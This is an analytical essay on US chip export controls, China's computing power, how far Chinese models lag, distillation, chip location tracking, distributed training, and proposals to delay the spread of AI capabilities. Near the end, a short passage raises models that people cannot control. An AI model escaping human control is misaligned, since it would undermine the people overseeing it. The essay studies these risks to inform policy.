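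The new rule addresses this gap more directly than any other. An operator in Malaysia that wants to keep buying American chips has a strong reason to comply, since it has no comparable supplier. How much access Chinese companies lose will depend on which licences the Commerce Department grants and on whether data centres report their customers' ownership honestly.

### Weaker chips and Chinese chips

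Export limits cap the power of each chip, but a buyer can connect any number of chips that fall just below the cap. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards, designed for gaming and graphics work, have less memory than data-centre chips and lack the fast connections that large training runs need, so they are better suited to running smaller models. Nvidia has also responded to each new limit by designing chips that fit under it, such as the H800 that DeepSeek used for V3 and the later H20.

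China's own production is harder to assess, because forecasts differ depending on which part of the chip is counted. The research company SemiAnalysis counted processors in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of that capacity to Huawei's Ascend processors, it could produce tens of millions a year.

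A usable AI chip needs memory as well as a processor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* puts the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. The 2027 share, about one forty-fifth, is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Unless the memory shortage eases, Chinese chips are unlikely to replace American ones soon.

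The same paper argues that there is little current or historical evidence that such controls give a lasting advantage, and that Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, aims to slow them down by restricting sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines and advanced etching tools to China, including to companies such as SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker ChangXin. As introduced in April 2026, the bill gave allied governments 150 days to adopt similar limits before the United States imposed its own on their companies.

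### Where China's compute comes from

Epoch counts nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China acquired legally or produced at home. This implies roughly 1.2 million from those two sources.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese production, through 2025 | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million (median 660,000) |
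| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million |

The first two rows add up to about 1.9 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a total of about 2.7 million including rented chips. That would leave about 800,000 rented chips, near the bottom of the range, but this is only suggestive because the two counts use different data. ChinaTalk also estimated that China's AI industry would need 2.8 million for its known work, though the writer admitted that this involved a lot of guessing.

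If these estimates are about right, smuggling and renting supply about half of China's compute, and closing both channels would hurt Chinese developers badly. China could still build large clusters, because the remaining 1.2 million chips would be more than 70 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese compute at the end of 2027.

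The United States still has far more total computing power than China, though estimates of its lead vary by source and date. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at about 16 to one, while comparing the American cloud companies' 16 million H100-equivalents with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million for China gives a ratio of only about six to one. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling alone could bring in the millions of chips China would need to close the gap.

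### Checking where chips are

Customs officers can inspect a chip once, at the border. Some researchers and members of Congress want chips to report their location afterwards. One method uses a feature of modern Nvidia chips that lets each chip prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs and returns it. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

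*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2*

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy, so an inspector would have to follow it up.

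Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so it does not need a new kind of chip. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Then, around the beginning of December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for American government audits. The requirement applies to only one group of customers, and outsiders have not yet shown how reliable the software is.

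The Chip Security Act would make something like this compulsory. The original bill, introduced in May 2025 and quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would have made the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The later text allows either location tracking or monitoring of a company's chip stock. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

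Location checks help against smuggling but not against renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. The AI Overwatch Act therefore also has provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and these could give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

Preventing a dangerous training run would also require officials to know what the chips were doing. Barnett wants monitoring that can tell training from inference without revealing everything else a company runs. If states did not trust this monitoring, they could demand full access to one another's workloads. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off, which would also end their ordinary commercial use. Military data centres would be especially hard to inspect, since few governments would admit foreign inspectors.

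### Laws that count training compute

Some laws regulate models according to the compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, but may still train and release it. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government above a compute threshold ten times higher.

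A FLOP threshold helps officials decide which models to examine, and a developer can estimate a model's total before training begins. But the threshold is a poor guide to ability. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the European limit, while pretraining DeepSeek's V3, whose later version R1 alarmed Washington, took only about a third of it. Chatham House still recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control, along with limits on how people query the strongest models and checks on who rents computing power. It argues that getting round all of them would cost an adversary much more than getting round one.

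### Training across distant sites

Every limit on cluster size assumes that a large training run needs its chips close together. This is normally true because the chips combine their weight updates after every training step, and a connection between cities is far slower than the cables inside a building.

A method called local training reduces that traffic. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for *H* steps without contacting the others. Then the sites average their copies,

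*new weights = (weights from site 1 + … + weights from site K) / K*

and each continues from the average. With two bytes per weight, each site sends roughly

*data per step = 2 × parameters / H bytes*

so communication falls *H*-fold. Llama 3.1 405B's weights take up 810 gigabytes, which need about 11 minutes to cross a link of 10 gigabits per second. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds. If the sites exchanged weights after every step, they would spend more than 98% of the time waiting. With *H* = 500, they would calculate for 83 minutes and wait for 11, or about 12% of the time.

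While the sites work separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them can produce a worse model than continuous exchange would. A larger *H* saves more traffic but allows more drift. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that eight groups of chips exchanging results every 500 steps matched ordinary training, although they had tested only small models. The following year, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's total and about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's.

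Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the computation it needs. Matching Llama 3.1 405B's run in 80 days would take about 21 sites with 750 H100s each, and matching Grok 4's in three months would take about 240 such sites, assuming no loss from drift or waiting. Only a large company or a state could assemble that many chips. Training across sites matters more for models that need only a few thousand chips.

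Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on clusters too small for governments to monitor. He suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters. This makes sense because in basic local training each site has to hold the whole model, plus the extra data that training requires. If that failed, governments could lower the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

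## What the shortage of chips has done to Chinese developers

The American controls leak, but they still leave Chinese AI companies with far fewer chips than their American rivals. These companies have most of the other things the optimists' argument assumes. They read the same papers, and 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more and more of them stay there to work. China is therefore the closest thing to a test of how a chip shortage affects people who already know the methods. The test is imperfect because Chinese developers also have less money than American ones and have trained on American models' answers.

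### How large the shortage is

The 16-to-one ratio that 80,000 Hours gives for computing power matches an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute compared the leading American AI companies with the Chinese ones and included the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Estimates of the ratio between whole countries are much lower. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses a ratio of five. It notes that many AI companies and other users share each country's chips, so a national total is a poor guide to what any one developer has.

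The other figure from 80,000 Hours, that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, covers only production. It is close to the top of the range of 21 to 49 that the Institute for Progress calculated for 2026, assuming China got no American chips. China has more computing power than its production suggests because it buys, smuggles and rents American chips. If all of that stopped, the ratio of computing power available to the two countries would move towards 50 over several years as older chips wore out.

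Export controls explain only part of the shortage. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. These companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If they would pay American prices without the controls, they got less than a sixth as much new compute, mostly because of their smaller budgets. But the effects of small budgets and export controls are hard to separate, because companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Kyle Chan told Congress that start-ups lack compute because of both the controls and limited capital. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

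China's own chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. Huawei's 910C came close to Nvidia's H200, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* finds a much bigger gap between Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and the Nvidia chip performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. The Huawei chip also has half as much memory and reads it about a fifth as fast.

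The shortage is most visible after training, when developers have to run their models for users. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and soon had to admit to users that it was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites a report that DeepSeek postponed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint sees this lack of capacity as one reason Chinese developers publish their weights. Foreign hosting companies can buy Nvidia's chips, so they can serve customers that the developer can't.

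RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole industry. A company can put most of its chips into one large run and produce a competitive model, but then has few left for experiments or customers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, American developers have made every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

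CAISI, the American government's testing centre, got a similar result when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI placed the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek had claimed that V4 Pro roughly matched the much newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's tests it came close to the best American models only in mathematics. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and notes that the index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, shows a fairly steady gap.

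Some widely quoted figures make the gap between American and Chinese models look small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in the summer, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a long gap in time. If the best score rises by 1% a month, a 6% lead equals a lead of six months. SPAR (2026), an AI research programme, found that the size of the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

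Even a lag measured in months depends on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 was behind the American frontier when it came out in July. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and, using preliminary scores, 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at programming. Epoch's index is the better guide to general ability because its method accounts for how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from one another, though somebody who only wants a programming model might care more about the Artificial Analysis index.

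These are all backward-looking lags, which measure the time since the frontier had the follower's present ability. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's present ability. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach its estimated index score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one when the leader has been improving faster than the follower, and projecting it assumes that the follower's trend will continue.

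Benchmarks probably understate how far Chinese models lag in general ability. Epoch dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag to account for this. scaling01 also argues that K3 needs more reasoning tokens than American models to reach the same answer, which the scores don't reflect. Developers' own scores are an even weaker basis for comparison. SPAR found them 5 percentage points higher on average than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

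A benchmark can also overstate the lag. Developers release models every few months, so a company about to publish a new one is further ahead than its last release suggests. An overall score hides skills in which a follower has already caught up. Chinese developers may not be aiming for the highest score. Epoch AI suggests that some might compete on price, and in CAISI's tests V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

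Most of this evidence fits a general lag of six to eight months for public models, and perhaps two months more if unreleased models are counted. The lag may be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that gap comes from recent changes to the index's tests that slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware thought the lag could reach nine months.

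### How much of the lag the chips explain

If American companies have 16 times the compute, a lag of six or seven months looks short. The Institute for Progress tried to explain it in two steps, which ChinaTalk describes. It first estimated, from how capability has grown with compute in the past, that the extra compute should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese developers win back about 6.5 months of this lead by distillation, drawing on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the observed lag.

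A short formula reproduces these numbers. Call a developer's compute, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, its effective compute. If it grows *g*-fold a year for both sides, and the leader has *R* times as much, then

*lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)*

With *R* = 16, a 13-month lag requires *g* to be about 13. That is plausible, because frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year and the cautious estimate for algorithms is a threefold gain, which together make 12. Each doubling of the compute advantage then adds 3.25 months to the lag. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and quadrupling the follower's chips removes two of them, which shortens the lag by 6.5 months. This explains how 80,000 Hours can say both that distillation closes half the gap and that it is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

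The table also applies the formula to the national ratio of five, the tenfold disadvantage that Epoch AI considers typical of companies short of compute, and the production ratio of 50. The faster growth rate is based on the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated from test scores.

| American advantage in compute | Lag at 12-fold yearly growth (months) | Lag at 24-fold yearly growth (months) | Lag at 12-fold growth if distillation equals four times the chips (months) |
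|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 12.2 |

With a compute ratio of five, compute alone predicts roughly the lag that Epoch measures, leaving no difference for distillation to explain. Adding a fourfold gain from distillation would put China only one month behind, which no general index shows. The claim that distillation closes half the gap therefore depends on the ratio of 16. A ratio between individual developers is more relevant than a national one because individual companies train the models. For ratios of 10 to 16 and a lag of seven months, something other than compute closes between a fifth and a half of the gap, depending on the growth rate.

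Chinese developers may benefit from more than distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A company that trails by a few months can buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning after their price has dropped, read about promising techniques, and copy whatever has already worked. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from following. If they are nine months behind, as its allowance for unreleased models suggests, they would be more than 15 months behind without this help, which is more than the 13 months that compute can account for. Either Chinese developers have other disadvantages, such as less money for data and staff, or the estimated gain from drafting is too high.

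The calibration on R1 is another weak point. Epoch AI found that, for the small models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on a science test and a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test, so any single figure for all skills is a judgement. DeepSeek also had the complete reasoning of its own model to work with, whereas American companies hide their models' full reasoning from outsiders. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Chinese companies had found a way to get at that reasoning until OpenAI and Anthropic moved to close the gap.

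Other analysts disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without it, which is close to the Institute for Progress's result. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's answers are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that they are not the main cause of Chinese progress.

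Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that distillation makes up more for a shortage of data than for a shortage of chips. Independent start-ups use it because they have few users to learn from, while developers inside large companies can train on data from their parent's other businesses. If so, blocking distillation would hurt Moonshot more than Alibaba. However, Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all, so having plenty of data does not seem to remove the incentive to distill.

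In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told his AI staff to stop distilling other companies' models. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would hardly let it overtake anyone. He also acknowledged that giving it up was causing the company to fall behind. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report by The Information that the order was also meant to avoid angering the White House. Zhang's account is useful evidence because he had reason to measure the effect of giving up distillation, but one company's experience can't show how many months it sets a developer back.

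The formula also implies that cutting off chips would lengthen the lag by less than the size of the cut suggests. Even with no foreign chips, China would trail by about 19 months at 12-fold growth, or 12 months with distillation. This assumes that the relation holds at ratios nobody has observed, and that Chinese compute keeps growing as fast as American compute. If it grows more slowly, the lag lengthens every year.

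### Delays in the autumn of 2026

Two recent changes may show how much Chinese developers depend on American chips and the outputs of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil, and since 19 November the American rule on rented chips has limited Chinese developers' access to data centres abroad.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November, contains the first reports of the effects, from unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One source said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source said the new chip rule could delay this until the first quarter of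 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is the worst case, since the rule still lets Chinese companies rent chips up to its limit. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would add about three months to the average lag users see, even if Moonshot's research continued at the same speed. The average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six.

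Some later reports make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Tom's Hardware wrote that Z.ai had delayed its release because of reduced access to advanced chips, but Reuters reported that the safeguards had caused part of the delay and that the chip rule threatened to extend it. Companies also miss release dates for many ordinary reasons, and a 3-trillion-parameter model is a large step for Z.ai, whose GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai has found a way to progress without a larger model.

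There is better evidence that the rule has reduced demand for rented chips. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia have begun sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. The price may have fallen for other reasons, such as new supply. If Chinese companies lost capacity in November, the effect would not yet be visible in public models, because those released that month had finished most of their training earlier.

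Zilan Qian observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published in December, that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this partly to fear of losing a race and partly to the shock of DeepSeek's success. Many people took one strong model, R1, as proof that the controls had failed, but a single strong or late model is poor evidence of whether they work.

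### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Opponents of the controls argue that the shortage of chips made Chinese developers better. The analyst Alvin Graylin told DW that the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". According to AI Under Heaven, China leads the world in research that makes models cheaper to run, such as DeepSeek's method of shrinking the memory that attention needs. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts a lean Chinese approach with American developers' heavy use of compute.

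Scarcity could have caused Chinese developers' efficiency work without leaving them better off. Epoch AI points out that savings narrow a gap only if they help one side more than the other. Google and OpenAI can also use the methods that DeepSeek publishes. Chinese developers may gain more than others from saving memory, their worst bottleneck, but none of this shows that they improved faster than they would have with more chips.

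K3 is weak evidence for lean development because it is one of the largest published models. scaling01 says that K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's own tests, but scaling01 says Opus 4.8 is probably much smaller.

People in the industry disagree about whether Chinese developers can catch up. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States may be widening. Speakers on a panel covered in eWeek's article *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* similarly said that American companies can pursue several lines of research at once and may never disclose some of them. On the same panel, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese.

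Controls that keep Nvidia out of China give Huawei a protected market and Chinese companies a reason to put up with its worse software. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Each developer that switches becomes a Huawei customer that might otherwise never have tried its chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes such predictions seriously and concludes that controls can slow Chinese efforts but not stop them.

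Ren had reasons to sound confident in front of Xi, and a share of the whole chip industry is easier to raise than a share of the best AI chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of computing speed and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks. The production ratio of 50 shows how far the industry has to go. Controls have probably made Beijing and Chinese companies invest more in domestic chips, but they have also denied them the machines and memory that would have made the investment pay off sooner. The evidence so far suggests that this denial has mattered more than the added investment, though that could change within a few years if Chinese memory makers catch up.

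### Why small groups are a different case

Chinese companies are a poor guide to what a terrorist cell or a university laboratory could do. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which these groups could hardly assemble, and the other leading Chinese developers include some of the largest technology companies in the world. These companies also employ engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. The seven-month lag applies to companies with perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute. Somebody with eight chips has 1/256 as many as DeepSeek used, so the formula above is not reliable for them.

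China's record doesn't isolate the effect of the chip shortage. Some of China's strength comes from a national effort that would exist without any shortage, and some of its weakness comes from having far less capital than Silicon Valley. Access to chips is also evidently not enough to produce a frontier model. European companies face none of the controls aimed at China, and scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has so far shown little interest in doing so seriously.

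The Chinese shortage still affects small groups, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone with a server can run a model that these companies needed thousands of chips to make. If the November rule does lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases to a year, people who depend on open weights will also wait longer for the next model, unless an American or European developer publishes an equally strong one.

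## What a temporary barrier buys

Chip control has so far mostly achieved delay, such as a longer wait for the next open model. The value of that delay depends on what people do with the time. It also depends on how much a government could still fix after acting too late, which differs a lot between chips and methods.

### What governments could undo

Barnett judges how easily governments could reverse each of his fifteen developments. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The table lists the developments that concern methods, weights and chips.

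| Development | Barnett's rating | What a reversal would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible | No known way |
| Release of a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Deleting every copy, which nobody can verify |
| Training across distant sites | Difficult | Monitoring smaller clusters or internet traffic |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Finding the chips and moving them to monitored sites |
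| Governments lose track of new chip production | Difficult | Bringing more factories under inspection |
| Chip owners evade monitoring | Reversible | Better monitoring, or switching the chips off |

The ratings seem to measure whether governments could still respond after a method is published, since a method for training across distant sites is as hard to withdraw as any other. Governments could respond to that method by monitoring smaller clusters, but they have no similar response once a dangerous model can be trained on a single graphics card.

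Control of hardware can't be freely regained once chips have spread, either. Barnett is gloomier about chips in his text than in his table, and writes that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Some states might refuse to cooperate, and others might stockpile chips because they expected a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be enough for 6,600 clusters of 100 chips.

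Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at a few years, so a government that stopped further leaks could wait for the chips it had already lost to fail. But better methods make the surviving chips more useful in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then after three years one chip can do training that took 216 such chips at the start.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while the measures are still cheap. He wants new chips to work only if they continuously prove their location. He also wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent from large data centres instead. Neither measure would stop ordinary use, although a state that distrusts American cloud companies would have good reason to object to the second.

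### The case that delay is enough

Optimists think limited access to chips can help even if it only delays the spread of an ability. Large developers will probably discover dangerous abilities first, and Pilz and colleagues call the time before others catch up the "critical period". In that time, the developer can test its model and warn officials, companies can use the model to build defensive tools, and governments can restrict other things attackers need, such as laboratory equipment. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes want to "buy time" by keeping compute from irresponsible groups.

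Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy on this interval in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calling it an adaptation buffer. She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Chip controls can help at the frontier, because few groups can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a world-class cluster, but she considers the controls useless against somebody with eight GPUs in a basement. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper until almost anyone can afford it.

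She would use the buffer to build defences, many of which don't involve AI. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that restricting who gets an AI capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm the capability does at any given level of access.

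The buffer, as Toner draws it, starts before the ability exists:

*buffer = date when the ability is widely available − date when people can clearly foresee it*

Governments can lengthen this period at either end. They can push back the later date, for instance by persuading companies to keep the newest models closed for a while, or bring the earlier date forward with better forecasts and tests. Six months of extra warning is as useful as six months of extra delay, and it doesn't require controlling anybody's chips.

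### How long the interval lasts

How soon a small group gains an AI capability depends on its quickest route. At the likely rates of progress, a group training its own model on 750 H100s would take two or three years to match today's frontier models, while a group relying on open weights would wait about four to seven months. Cutting the first group's chips by 90% would add 10 to 15 months to its wait, but the same cut would not delay a group that downloads its model. Chip controls therefore delay small groups mainly by slowing the companies that publish weights.

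Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who think AI will behave much like earlier technologies, reach a similar figure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They put the gap between the frontier and what the public can use at "a few months, not years". They argue that if restrictions on access can gain no more time than that, the urgent job is to build defences.

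Hacking is one test of what defenders can do in such a window. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. By August the open model GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Chrome test, so defenders had a head start of about four months on that kind of work. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack the means to defend themselves. Nobody can count the attacks Glasswing prevented, but it did not stop GLM-5.3 from turning published Firefox fixes into attacks.

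Defenders have coped with a similar change before. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders gained more because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. They also admit that the internet's early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. The defences took far longer than four months to build.

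The record in biology is less encouraging. When Toner wrote in early 2025, OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and she thought the buffer for that ability had already begun. By January 2026, an open model matched Grok 4, a stronger system from summer 2025, on general tests. Those tests don't show whether the open model helps a beginner in a laboratory, but if it does, the buffer lasted about a year. Kapoor and Narayanan still list better screening of synthetic biology orders among the things governments should start doing, and they call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming".

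### When attack is easier than defence

A better model may not be able to stop a new pathogen that a worse model helped create. Even then, people can use the time the barrier provides to strengthen obstacles outside AI. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and tighter checks on materials and equipment work whether the instructions came from a model or a textbook. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will always be enough, because they expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

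Some researchers also worry about models that people can't control. A stronger model would then be no use for defence, because it would be part of the problem. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this risk. Pilz and colleagues consider a voluntary pause among leading developers, but warn that it would work only while few groups had the ability to build the model that the leaders had agreed not to build. More groups would gain that ability each year. They think governments may have to prepare ways of limiting such abilities early, including moratoria on particular areas of research.

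How much time a pause would gain depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Limits on research

People who think a few years are not enough need chip controls that last, and the controls can't last if methods keep improving. Scher, Barnett and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would restrict both chips and the development of better methods. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until people know how to build it safely, which they expect might take decades.

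The United States and China would lead the agreement, and it would sort new training runs by size. Existing models could keep running.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule | Past models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring | GPT-3 |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted | AlphaFold |

The top limit is so strict that it would have ruled out training Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and setting it too high would be worse than setting it too low.

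Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the slower speed that Meta's cluster averaged, reaching 10²⁴ would take closer to six years. At either speed, a private owner could do small experiments but would struggle to reach the forbidden zone.

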